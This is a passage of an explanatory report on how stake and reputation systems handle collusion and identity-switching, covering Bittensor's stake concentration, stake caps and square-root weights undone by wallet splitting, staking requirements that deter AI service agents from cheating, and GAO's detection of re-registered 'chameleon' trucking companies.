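The number of wallets needed for a majority is also unclear. Some subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than the 256 that can now take part at once, so the count probably includes many that joined and later left. One percent of 10,000 wallets is 100, which is a large group to collude. The daily snapshots are more informative because a majority in them typically took 1 to 2 percent of wallets, or about three to five in a full subnet of 256.

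Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every holder's squared share. Its median among validators was 0.06, the same as for 17 validators of equal size. US competition authorities would call a market with that score unconcentrated, although the Gini coefficient for the same validators was about 0.98. A few validators can still control such a subnet. If five hold slightly more than 10 percent each and many small ones share the rest, the five have a majority of the stake even though the index is below 0.06.

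As with UMA's voters, one owner may have several wallets, and a wallet may also control tokens that belong to many owners. Many TAO holders delegate their tokens to a validator in return for part of its rewards. The validator then scores miners with the weight of the combined stake.

### What the correlations can show

Lui and Sun also calculated how closely stake, reward and performance were related in each subnet:

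| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The correlations between stake and reward are weak evidence for the conclusion that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. Validators' pay is supposed to rise with their stake. Miners' pay depends on the stake of the validators who score them, and their own stake is not in the formula. Successful miners may leave their earnings staked, so high rewards could lead to large stakes rather than the reverse.

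The measure of performance is a bigger problem. For miners, Lui and Sun used Bittensor's "trust" score, the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after the network cuts high scores. In the example above, Miner 2 keeps its whole score and has a trust of 1. Miner 1 does better work, but its score drops from 0.492 to 0.100, for a trust of 0.20. Trust measures agreement among validators, so its weak link with reward can't show whether good work goes unpaid. Finding that out would require testing the miners' output independently.

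Trust is also a problem in one of the paper's proposed reforms, which would base miners' pay partly or wholly on it. The reform raised the correlation between "performance" and reward by as much as 0.36, but in the example it would shift even more of the pay to Miner 2.

### Disputes since the redesign

Lui and Sun's data end on February 12, 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Before the change, the 64 largest validators decided the division. Now each subnet has its own token, and TAO holders influence the division by staking in the subnets they prefer. The change could have spread influence more widely or moved it to whoever has the most money to stake.

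Later figures on concentration are scarce. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026), an article based on a company announcement, reports that Yuma, a subsidiary of Digital Currency Group, had staked $200 million. That would have been about 6 percent of the value of all TAO in March 2026. The article does not break the stake down by subnet.

The main public dispute has been about Bittensor's founders rather than its largest stakers. Covenant AI, which had trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on the network, left after accusing co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than outsiders realized. It alleged that its subnets had stopped receiving new tokens and that visible token sales had put it under economic pressure. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported that Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by about 18 percent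 and that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

Three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, whose names are not public, hold Bittensor's administrative keys. Any two of them can upgrade the blockchain, and so change the network's rules, without a vote of stakeholders, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. A second organization, the Rao Foundation, runs the computers that add new blocks.

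Lui and Sun warn that someone with 51 percent of the stake could reverse or censor transactions. Under this arrangement, however, stake doesn't decide who produces blocks. Whoever holds a majority of the stake in a subnet can still decide who gets paid there, unless the key holders intervene.

Steeves has published a plan to decentralize the protocol fully by about December 2027. Under the new system, other groups would review the key holders' proposals before they took effect. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* warns that the review will add no check until those groups have members.

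### Does staking make the rich richer?

When rewards are proportional to stake, large holders receive more new tokens than small holders, but their share of the stake doesn't grow if everyone keeps their rewards staked. For example, a validator with 30 percent of the stake receives 30 percent of the new tokens and still has 30 percent of the stake afterward.

Many blockchains instead hold a lottery in which each coin has an equal chance of winning the next reward. Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, prove that this doesn't change anyone's expected share either. For someone who owns n of the N existing coins when the reward is R coins:

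expected new share = (n + R × n/N) ÷ (N + R) = n/N

If a holder has 30 of 100 coins and the reward is 10 new coins, the holder has a 30 percent chance of winning it and raising their share to 36.4 percent, and a 70 percent chance of seeing their share fall to 27.3 percent. Their expected share stays at 30 percent. Larger holders win more often, but their share falls by more percentage points each time someone else wins.

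Luck can change actual shares a lot if the rewards are large compared with the initial supply. If two people start with one coin each and every reward is one coin, each person's final share is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. If they start with 1,000 coins each, the standard deviation of their final shares is about 1.1 percentage points.

Luck is a greater risk for small holders. With 100 coins at the start, the standard deviation of the final share is 3 percentage points for someone who starts with 10 percent and 1 point for someone who starts with 1 percent. Roşu and Saleh describe the smaller share as more stable, which is true in percentage points, but 1 point is the smaller holder's entire initial share. *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022) compares final shares with initial ones and finds that very small holders' shares tend to shrink toward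 nothing, while large holders' shares barely change. The average small holder's share stays the same because a few get very lucky. Bittensor pays its validators every round without a lottery, so this kind of luck should matter much less there.

Small departures from proportional rewards can have large effects. *Do the Rich Get Richer?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the lottery on the NXT blockchain, where each holder gets a random number divided by their stake and the lowest result wins. A holder with 20 percent of the stake wins only 12.5 percent of the time against someone with the other 80 percent. If the lottery continues long enough, one holder will almost certainly end up with everything.

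Bittensor's rewards also stop being proportional to stake when a majority holder abuses its power. Validator A had 51 percent of the stake and collected 84 percent of the validators' pay. If the validators' combined pay adds 10 percent to the total stake and all of it stays staked, A's share of the stake rises to 54 percent.

### What concentrates stake

Fixed costs favor large holders even when rewards are proportional to stake. If stakers earn 10 percent a year and running a validator costs $12,000 a year, someone with $2 million staked earns 9.4 percent after costs, while someone with $200,000 staked earns 4 percent.

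The smaller holder would do better to delegate. If a large validator takes 10 percent of the rewards as commission, the delegator earns 9 percent a year with no work. The delegator still owns the tokens, but the validator gains their voting power and can add the commission to its own stake. Delegators can leave a validator that scores dishonestly, but they have little reason to check its scores while the rewards keep arriving.

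Some rewards go only to certain participants. A subnet's owner receives 18 percent of its new tokens regardless of stake. Bittensor's root network, which pays rewards from across the subnets, has limited places. When it is full, a newcomer replaces the member with the least stake, according to Bittensor's *Governance*.

Proportional rewards also preserve any initial inequality. Bittensor didn't reserve tokens for its founders or investors, but people who joined early could earn tokens when there were fewer competitors. To catch up, later participants would have to buy tokens from early ones or earn more than a proportional share.

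Tylinski, Satybaldy and Tasca (2025), in *Consensus Power Inequality*, list similar causes, including delegation, economies of scale and the advantages of early adopters. They found that control of Ethereum became more concentrated after it replaced mining with staking in September 2022. Its Gini coefficient rose from about 0.70 to 0.85. But they counted 44 mining pools and miners before the change and 100 staking pools and stakers after it, so some of the increase may come from including more small participants.

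Bittensor's data show no clear sign that stake becomes steadily more concentrated. In Lui and Sun's study, older subnets had lower Herfindahl-Hirschman scores, a measure of concentration, and the scores leveled off near 0.08 after about six months. However, the study compares subnets of different ages, and the older ones may always have been more popular.

Roşu and Saleh warn against reading their result as general support for giving votes to stakeholders. Their model covers blockchains where anyone can check whether a block follows the rules. When a vote requires judgment, the people with the most tokens may not be the best informed. Bittensor's validators cast votes that require judgment, so even a perfectly stable distribution of stake would not ensure good scores.

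### Caps, square roots and split wallets

The simplest remedy for concentrated stake is to limit how much of it counts. Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, the level that 88 percent of wallets fall below. When they applied this cap to Bittensor's past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. In a full subnet, that would be around 50 wallets instead of three to five.

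But they applied the cap to wallets set up when there was no cap, and did not consider how owners would respond. A holder above the limit could move the excess into new wallets, and all of it would count again. If the new wallets were small, they would also lower the 88th percentile, which would tighten the cap on everyone who had not split their stake.

A second approach reduces the weight of large stakes gradually. It borrows from quadratic voting, a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl in which the cost of votes is the square of the number bought, so a person's votes equal the square root of what they spend. Applied to stake, this gives a holder of 10,000 tokens ten times the weight of someone with 100 tokens, instead of 100 times.

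This works if each person has one account, but a blockchain wallet is free or nearly so. The holder can divide the 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets, each with a weight of 10, for a total of 1,000:

| Rule | Weight of 10,000 tokens in one wallet | In 100 equal wallets | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stake | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Cap of 1,000 per wallet | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
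| Square root | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Logarithm of stake plus 1 | 9.2 | 461 | 50 times |

Square-root voting could therefore leave honest participants worse off than no remedy. Suppose ten honest holders each keep 10,000 tokens in a single wallet, giving them a combined voting weight of 1,000. A dishonest holder who splits 10,000 tokens evenly across 100 wallets also has a weight of 1,000, and so gets half of the votes with 9 percent of the stake.

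A validator can get around square-root weighting by splitting its stake among very few wallets. In the three-validator example, square-root weights would reduce A's share from 51 percent to 42 percent and end its control of the subnet. If A divided its stake equally between two wallets, its combined share would be 50.7 percent and it would control the subnet again.

Any rule that gives large wallets less weight per token than small ones has the same problem, because holders can gain weight by splitting their stake across several wallets. A rule that gave large wallets more weight per token would encourage people to pool their stakes. Only proportional weight gives holders no reason to split or pool, but it leaves the largest holders in control.

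In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus*, Motepalli and Jacobsen (2025) tested square-root and logarithmic weights on stake data from ten blockchains. Measures of decentralization improved by an average of 51 percent with square roots and 132 percent with logarithms. Motepalli and Jacobsen note that some of these measures assume that validators don't collude, and validators with a common owner would cooperate. Logarithms did best but, as the table shows, they also give the largest reward for splitting.

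Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) compare three versions of the square-root rule in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* and state that two are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. The third lets voters apply the square root of their whole stake to each proposal instead of dividing it among them. They say this version is not vulnerable, but a holder who split 10,000 tokens among 100 wallets would still raise their weight on every proposal from 100 to 1,000. Their review of earlier work cites a paper that identifies the same weakness.

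Changing the required majority doesn't solve the problem either. If a miner's score needed the support of 60 percent of the stake, A could no longer push Miner 2's score up alone, but B and C couldn't protect Miner 1's score. Both miners would have a median of 0.1 and be paid equally. According to Bittensor's simulations, a 60 percent threshold gives honest validators no protection when they hold less than 60 percent of the stake.

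A cap could work if the network knew which wallets had the same owner. Analysts can sometimes work this out. Ovezik and colleagues, for example, describe linking Ethereum addresses that receive money from the same deposit address at an exchange. But people who want to avoid a cap can fund each wallet separately. Legal identity checks would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to run them, and Bittensor's participants can currently remain anonymous.

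The remaining option is to make wallets expensive. Bittensor already does this to some extent, since each subnet has a limited number of places and newcomers generally have to give up tokens to register. A cap might therefore work better there than in a system with unlimited free accounts. But A needed only one extra wallet to regain its majority under the square-root rule. To stop A, the price of a place would have to exceed what A could earn by controlling the subnet, and few small validators could afford that.

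## When abandoning a bad record pays

Where new names and wallets cost little, a cheat can escape a bad record by changing names, just as a large holder can get around a cap on stake by opening a second wallet. Whether the cheat gains by this depends on what honest work earns and how customers treat newcomers. In one economic model of the choice, an encounter is worth the same whatever the participants' records. In another, a good record brings in more business, and the cheat can steal from that business.

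### Strangers who can change their names

Friedman and Resnick imagine a large group in which everyone meets a random partner each period. Both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat, and they score points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

A player always earns one point more by cheating than by cooperating, but two players who both cheat earn nothing, while two who both cooperate earn one point each. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new players join. If α is 10 percent, players stay for ten periods on average.

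When names are permanent, players keep cooperating if everyone follows a simple rule, which is to cheat anyone who broke the rule last period and cooperate with everyone else. A player who breaks the rule gains one point now but loses two points next period if still in the game, which is 90 percent likely. On average, breaking the rule leaves the player 0.8 points worse off.

The rule fails when new names are free. A cheat takes two points, registers under a new name and meets another partner who trusts newcomers. As long as the others stay honest, it earns twice as much as they do, so they have an incentive to copy it.

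The players could instead punish the whole group by all cheating forever once anyone has cheated. Nobody would then want to cheat first, even under a new name. But a single vandal, or a lost connection that looks like bad faith, would end cooperation for good. Shorter punishments don't solve this in a large group. If 1,000 players each make a mistake in 1 percent of periods, there are about ten mistakes per period on average, so the punishment almost never stops.

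### Newcomers pay their dues

The players can also make a new name worth less than an old one. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer who meets a veteran in good standing must cooperate, while the veteran may cheat in periods chosen by a public random draw. Newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do veterans.

In a large group with few mistakes, veterans must collect dues in at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) of all periods to deter cheating, which is 58 percent in the example. A newcomer then earns about −0.05 points in its first period, instead of 1. A veteran that cheats out of turn gains one point but loses one point on average by starting over, allowing for the chance that it leaves the group before then.

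Because the rule deters nearly all deliberate cheating, almost everyone who pays dues is an honest player who is new or made a mistake. With each payment, the newcomer loses two points and the veteran gains only one. A typical player loses 1.05 points in dues at the start and later gains 0.53 from others, a net loss of about half a point out of a possible ten.

As a share of everyone's income, the loss is α/(2 − α). That is 0.5 percent when 1 percent of players leave each period, 5 percent when 10 percent leave and 14 percent when a quarter leave. *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) has a similar result for file-sharing networks, where penalizing all newcomers hurts performance significantly only if turnover is high. This rule would work badly in a market that thousands of new AI agents join every week.

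Friedman and Resnick prove that no other rule does much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Any rule that deters cheating has to leave veterans better off than newcomers, and the least wasteful way is to transfer something from newcomers to veterans. Starting newcomers on small jobs also makes a new name less attractive, but nobody receives what the newcomer gives up. A large group almost never has a period without any cheating, so a rule that waives dues after such a period would rarely waive them, though it sounds fairer.

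Real communities have treated newcomers less favorably than established members in several ways. On eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent their cards first. An online support group for parents of premature babies began verifying its members after an impostor had deceived them for months, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

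### Entry fees and lasting pseudonyms

A fee for each new name can replace the dues. In the example, a fee worth 1.11 points is enough, because a cheat has a 90 percent chance of staying and having to pay it. Newcomers can then expect fair treatment from the start, and the fee wastes nothing because somebody receives the money.

However, a fee that deters rich players can exclude poor ones. Suppose a dollar is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. The fee must be at least $111 to deter the rich player, but that is worth 111 points to the poor player, who expects to earn only ten in total and will stay away. Sharing the fees among existing players would repay those who stay a long time but not those who leave early, and it would encourage people to stay after losing interest.

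A system can also adjust how much it trusts newcomers. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) proposes giving them the highest starting reputation at which a member with a bad record would still lose by leaving and rejoining. Honest newcomers can therefore start with a fairly good score if rejoining is expensive, but no higher than the worst existing member if it is free.

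Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one lasting pseudonym for each area of activity, such as one auction site or a set of support groups. An intermediary issues the pseudonyms without learning who uses which. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
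2. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant takes out and shows to others.

Encryption software can do the same thing with digital keys. Players would distrust anyone without such a pseudonym, so cheats would gain nothing by returning under an ordinary name, and honest newcomers would not have to earn trust first. The scheme still needs someone to verify real identities, and a determined cheat could borrow a friend's. The intermediary might also guess who owns a pseudonym that appears right after an application, unless the applicant waits before using it.

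*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a version of this for AI agents. Each human principal would get at most one root credential, and every agent would be tied to its principal in a way others could check. A principal could still run many agents, but customers could see that they belonged to the same principal.

### When a good record is worth stealing from

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a newcomer and a respected veteran gain the same amount by cheating. In most markets the veteran handles more money and can steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli include this difference in their model in *Tempting the Agent*.

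The paper describes an agent's record by its level, meaning how good the ratings are, and its depth, meaning how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and a higher value of either brings in more business. In the paper's simulations, business is proportional to the square root of their product, so an agent with a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.9 gets three times as much business as one with the same level and a depth of 0.1.

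Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes some of the money that customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it loses its stake and has to rebuild its business. Looking at a single period, stealing pays if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] × v − κR > 0

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Money that customers entrust to the agent in the period | $100 |
| θ | Share of v that a cheat can take | 0.5 |
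| f | Share of v that an honest agent earns as its fee | 0.05 |
| κS | Required stake as a share of v, all of which a cheat loses | 0 at first |
| a | Cost of locking up $1 of stake for one period | 0.02 |
| κR | Direct cost of getting back into business | $10 |

Without a stake, the agent can steal $50 or earn $5 honestly. Stealing therefore brings in $45 more, or $35 more after the $10 cost of getting back into business. Each dollar of stake reduces this gain by 98 cents, because the cheat loses the dollar but avoids the 2 cents that an honest agent pays to keep it locked up. The gain disappears once the stake exceeds 35/98 of volume, or about 36 percent.

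The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. If good work costs the agent $5, then stealing gains $40 and the stake has to be about 41 percent. The agent could also save the $5 by working carelessly without stealing. In this model, careless work leads to bad ratings but no slashing, so a stake large enough to prevent theft doesn't guarantee good service.

### Counting future income

An agent that cheats also gives up the fees its record would have earned later. The model multiplies income by a factor β for each period the agent waits for it, and β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often. The paper gives exact formulas for the limiting case in which ratings never change an honest agent's record. This case approximates a market where each job changes the record very little.

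The table applies them to the same example without a stake. It assumes that a new identity attracts $1 of business per period and that the agent works honestly after stealing once.

| Business per period | Always honest, β = 0.8 | Steal once, β = 0.8 | Always honest, β = 0.95 | Steal once, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.50 | −$4.80 | $10 | −$4.05 |
| $50 | $12.50 | $15.20 | $50 | $15.95 |
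| $100 | $25 | $40.20 | $100 | $40.95 |

When β is 0.8, agents with less than about $39 of business do better by staying honest, because re-entering the market would cost too much compared with what they could steal. Agents with more business do better by stealing, so customers who choose the most established agents run the greatest risk. When β is 0.95, honesty always pays more, and its advantage grows with the agent's record.

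Without a stake, a better record makes stealing more tempting if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), meaning that the agent can steal more from each dollar of business than the future fees on that dollar are worth. In the example, the two are equal when β is 0.9. This rule describes only whether temptation rises or falls with the record. An agent that moves from $10 to $30 of business when β is 0.8 is more tempted but still does better by staying honest.

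Future income also reduces the stake needed. For the agent with $100 of business, a stake of about 17 percent is enough when β is 0.8, less than half of what the one-period formula requires. When β is 0.95, the agent needs no stake.

These results become less reliable when ratings change a record quickly. In the paper's numerical solutions, the boundary between honest and dishonest agents moves further from where the formula puts it as each new rating counts for more. Temptation can then rise with the record over part of its range and fall over the rest.

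### Keeping a damaged name

An agent with a good record can cheat without needing a new identity afterward. Suppose its level and depth are both 0.9, and each period's new evidence counts for 10 percent of the record. If it steals and gets the worst possible rating, its level drops to 0.81 but its depth hardly changes, and it loses only about 5 percent of its business. A new identity in the simulations starts at 0.01 on both measures and would get about 1 percent as much business as the old one.

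*Tempting the Agent* finds that stealing is generally the best choice for a wider range of records when cheats can stay under a damaged name than when they must start again. This differs from Friedman and Resnick, for whom starting again is the way to escape punishment, because the two models assume different reactions to a bad record. A cheat will choose whichever option leaves it better off. It will keep its name if customers overlook one theft in a long history, but take a new one if they avoid it completely. Once it is better off with a new name, harsher ratings add no further punishment.

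The cost of re-entry therefore limits how severe a reputation penalty can be. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) applies this to networks that pay hardware owners to provide services such as storage or wireless coverage. Providers that fail an audit go on probation and earn less. To deter them from registering again under a new identity, the combined cost of the new identity, the additional stake and the income lost while the old stake is locked up must at least equal the gain from escaping probation. Longer lockups help only up to a point, and all of these costs can also keep honest newcomers out.

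### What stakes cost honest agents

In the $100 example, a 36 percent stake costs an honest agent about 71 cents per period, or 14 percent of its $5 fee. The agent earns less from each additional customer, so it has less reason to do the careful work that attracts customers. *Tempting the Agent* proves that a larger stake requirement never improves the quality that an always-honest agent chooses to provide, and may lower it.

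If locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can make stealing relatively more attractive to the busiest agents because it makes honest work less profitable. In the slow-changing case, this never leads an honest agent to cheat as long as locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. The paper doesn't analyze stakes so large that they use up the whole fee. It recommends requiring only enough stake to prevent theft, and suggests paying interest on it to reduce the burden.

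Audits that wrongly fail honest agents add to the cost. In one of Qazi's examples, a provider needs 12 units of income per period to cover its costs and match what it could earn elsewhere. If it must also stake 10 units, with a 5 percent chance of losing them to a mistaken audit, it needs 13.5 units. Of the extra 1.5 units, 0.5 makes up for wrongful slashing and 1 pays for the locked-up capital.

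### When punishment is uncertain

*Tempting the Agent* assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. Suppose instead that the system catches only half of all thefts, and that an uncaught thief keeps its stake, name and business. By the one-period formula, the required stake then rises from 36 to 83 percent of volume. If the system catches only a quarter, the required stake is 185 percent of volume, and locking it up costs an honest agent $3.70 of its $5 fee.

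In Qazi's model, the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how much more often cheats fail audits than honest providers do. If honest providers fail 5 percent of the time and cheats fail 25 percent, the penalty must be at least five times the gain from cheating. If both fail equally often, no penalty deters cheating. This is a serious problem for AI services, where a cheap model's answers may be hard to tell from those of the expensive one the customer paid for.

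Partial slashing also becomes a weaker deterrent when an agent cheats repeatedly, because each slash leaves less stake to lose. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study providers who secretly substitute a cheaper AI model. Suppose this saves $20 per period, and the provider has staked $1,000, faces a 10 percent chance of an audit and loses 20 percent of its stake if caught. The expected penalty is $20, which just cancels the saving. But after one slash only $800 is left, the expected penalty drops to $16, and cheating pays from then on. A provider with a discount factor (β) of 0.95 would need to stake $1,380 at the start to remove the gain from constant cheating.

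Qazi's model avoids this by making providers refill their stake immediately after a slash. Taking the whole stake the first time would also work, but one mistaken audit could ruin an honest provider. Shang and colleagues propose more frequent audits and heavier slashing for providers with suspicious records. Their scheme imposes another form of dues on newcomers, who begin under some suspicion and face heavier penalties until they have passed enough audits.

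The calculations also require knowing the cost of re-entry. A platform knows its registration fee but can only guess how quickly a cheat will find new customers. If re-entry costs $1 instead of $10, the one-period threshold rises from 36 to 45 percent.

### Several identities at once

Both main models assume that a principal uses one identity at a time and starts over only after cheating. A principal could instead build up a second identity in advance. The second identity's existing income wouldn't make stealing more attractive, because the principal would earn that money anyway. Stealing would become more attractive if the first identity's customers moved to the second after the theft.

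For the agent with $100 of business and a β of 0.95, honesty is worth $100 and stealing about $41. If the agent has a second identity ready, pays nothing more to re-enter, and wins back $80 of business per period from customers looking for a replacement, stealing is worth $126. That is the $50 it steals plus $76 in future fees. Stealing is worth more than honesty whenever the second identity recovers more than about $53 of the lost business per period, before subtracting the cost of building that identity.

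An owner with several identities can also build a reputation more easily by having them vouch for each other. In a market where participants choose their own partners, the owner could even have a new identity pay its dues to an older one, and so keep the money.

Qazi rules this out by assuming one identity per machine, and notes that a provider with two identities on the same hardware could easily avoid probation. Device keys installed at the factory can enforce that limit for a wireless hotspot, but a software agent can move to another computer. Tying agents to a verified person would work better, because a person's second identity would share the first one's bad record and customers could ignore endorsements from the same owner. Tying them to a company would be weaker, because the owner can set up another company, as some trucking firms do after safety violations.

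## Trucking companies that re-register after violations

American trucking provides field evidence that firms discard bad records. Trucking, bus and moving companies, known as carriers, must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees their safety, if they work across state lines. Some register again under another name after the agency fines them or orders them off the road. Regulators call these companies chameleon or reincarnated carriers.

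### How a safety record attaches to a number

A company gets a US Department of Transportation (USDOT) number by giving the agency its name, officers, address, phone and tax number. A business that only hauls its own goods, such as a retail chain, can then start driving. A company that sells transport to others also needs operating authority, a license for a particular kind of work, which cost $300 in 2012.

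Inspectors and police report what they find under that number, so the company's crashes, roadside inspections, audits, fines and safety ratings build up in one file. An owner who gets a new number starts with an empty file but can keep the same trucks, drivers and customers.

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified 20 bus companies that were probably new versions of banned ones. One of the banned companies, in California, had not paid a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. GAO found its likely successor in a retail store, with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

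Another bus company kept running after FMCSA ordered it to stop. Two months after the order, in August 2008, one of its buses crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. At the time, a banned company could apply online with the same name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this.

Penalties did little to discourage re-registration. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), fines for evading the rules started at $200, less than the application fee. Higher fines would not necessarily have helped, because a company that owes more also saves more by abandoning its number. FMCSA officials described this as a balancing act. In theory, easy re-entry limits reputation penalties in the same way. The agency also couldn't refuse a company a second number just for having one already, since some companies have honest reasons for wanting two.

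### How GAO matched new companies to old ones

FMCSA did not know how many chameleons there were. To show how it could look for them, GAO compared about 326,000 companies that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every company registered since 1974. It scored each pair on seven details:

match score = (company name × officer name) + 2 × Social Security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number + phone + 0.5 × address

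Each detail counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. (A Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location.) Multiplying the two names means that neither adds anything unless both match. GAO chose the weights after talking to officials and counting how often each detail matched:

| Shared detail | Matching pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 10,032,429 | 0.5 |
| Company name | 3,073,264 | 1 if the officer also matches |
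| Officer name | 251,337 | 1 if the company name also matches |
| Dun & Bradstreet number | 909 | 2 |
| Employer tax number | 231 | 2 |
| Social Security number | 201 | 2 |

GAO flagged a new company if its best match with an old company scored above 1.5 and the old company had a possible motive to hide, such as a bankruptcy, a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating or a failing safety rating. One applicant in 2009 scored 2 because it had the same name, officer and phone number as an old company. GAO flagged it because the old company had been in a crash and FMCSA had shut it down. Another applicant scored 6.5 by matching an old company on six details, but GAO did not flag it because the old company had a clean record.

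The method flagged 759 new companies in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. About two-thirds of the increase came from growth in the number of applicants, and the flagged share rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 percent. GAO then checked what happened to the companies by the end of 2010:

| After registering | Flagged companies (5,640) | Other new companies (320,597) |
|---|---|---|
| Involved in a severe crash | 18% | 6% |
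| Fined by FMCSA | 6% | 2% |
| Ordered to stop operating | 7% | 11% |

A severe crash is one in which somebody was injured or killed. Crashes involving the flagged companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

GAO calculated crash rates per company rather than per mile driven, which probably exaggerates the difference in safety. Its comparison included thousands of new applicants that left the industry soon after applying. A chameleon takes over a working business, so it is likely to have more trucks on the road from the first day than a true beginner. The flagged companies may well drive less safely too, as their higher rate of fines suggests, but a fair test would compare companies with similar mileage. Land Line's *‘60 Minutes’ exposes trucking’s chameleon carrier problem* reported that the television program cited data in 2026 from the firm Fusable that chameleons are four times as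 likely to be in severe crashes.

### Why a match is not proof

An owner may form a new company after a divorce, a death in the family or a move to another state. Two strangers may pick the same company name. GAO also considered matching trucks and drivers but left them out of its final formula. A shared truck is weak evidence by itself because companies sell used trucks to each other.

GAO did not investigate the companies it flagged, but it tested whether the matches were all innocent. If all were innocent, old companies with a motive to hide should match new applicants no more often than old companies without one. In 2009, 0.58 percent of the companies with a motive matched a new applicant, compared with 0.23 percent of the others.

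These rates also give a rough idea of how many suspicions were wrong. If innocent matches were equally common in both groups, about 470 of the 1,198 matched companies with a motive, or 39 percent, would have matched for innocent reasons. The true figure could be higher, because companies in trouble have more honest reasons to reorganize, and GAO counted bankruptcy as a motive.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 would have cut the number of matches from 1,198 to 79. Few of the matches therefore involved a tax number, and most were based on names, phone numbers and addresses, which owners share or reuse for many reasons.

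The method also misses some chameleons. An owner who registers in a spouse's name with a new phone number may not match any existing record, and one who re-registers before FMCSA records a violation has no recorded motive. The actual number of chameleons in 2010 could therefore be higher or lower than 1,136.

To act against a company already operating, FMCSA had to prove that it was the old company under a new registration, and the standard for proving this varied by state. Florida required both companies to have the same officers, directors and shareholders, so putting a relative in one of those roles could defeat the case. In New York, the agency had difficulty if the two companies had ever operated at the same time. After a 2010 ruling left it unclear whether state or federal standards applied, officials in the agency's southern office said cases that had taken three to six weeks were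 taking six to twelve months.

Before a company has operating authority, the applicant has to satisfy the agency instead. FMCSA began vetting every new bus company for hire in 2008 and every household mover in 2009:

| Result by May 2011 | Bus companies | Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,075 | 1,173 |
| Rejected | 657 | 751 |
| Withdrew | 43 | 551 |
| Applied to haul freight instead | Not applicable | 527 |

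FMCSA did not vet freight companies at the time, and its officials suspected that some of the 527 movers switched to freight to avoid vetting. The agency rejected applicants for being chameleons, for being unfit in other ways, or for not answering its questions, so a rejection doesn't mean the applicant was a chameleon.

Vetting delayed honest applicants by anywhere from a few weeks to more than two months, during which a new for-hire company could not legally start work. A false match could add questions about a business the owner had never heard of. GAO found that most of the companies FMCSA vetted had no chameleon attributes. It argued that if FMCSA looked for matches first, it could also screen freight companies with two or three more staff, although FMCSA thought it would need more than that.

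### From matching to face scans

FMCSA adopted most of this. It began testing GAO's formula in June 2013 and extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight companies, in February 2016, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. In 2012 it also issued a rule that lets it merge the records of two companies that are really one, after weighing 13 factors that include shared owners, managers, equipment, drivers and insurance. A company that operates in defiance of an order can now be fined up to $29,980 a day. But Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers*, a lawyers' guide from 2026, describes enforcement of the ban up to then as "essentially nonexistent".

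The problem persisted. FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets* examined 32 companies that together reported 38 trucks to the government, though roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082 different vehicles under their registration numbers. Inspectors had stopped one Ford pickup 15 times in 12 states, under seven companies' numbers. Honest sales or leases could explain some of the shared vehicles, but probably not that pickup.

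These owners appear to have used several registration numbers at once as well as one after another, partly because a company that reports a single truck pays less for insurance. They also benefit from the 18-month wait for a safety audit, which might have served as a mild form of newcomers' dues. FMCSA now receives more than 150,000 registrations a year and can't audit most of the new companies in time. According to FreightWaves, an owner whose number attracts attention can let it lapse and start another 18 months with a clean record.

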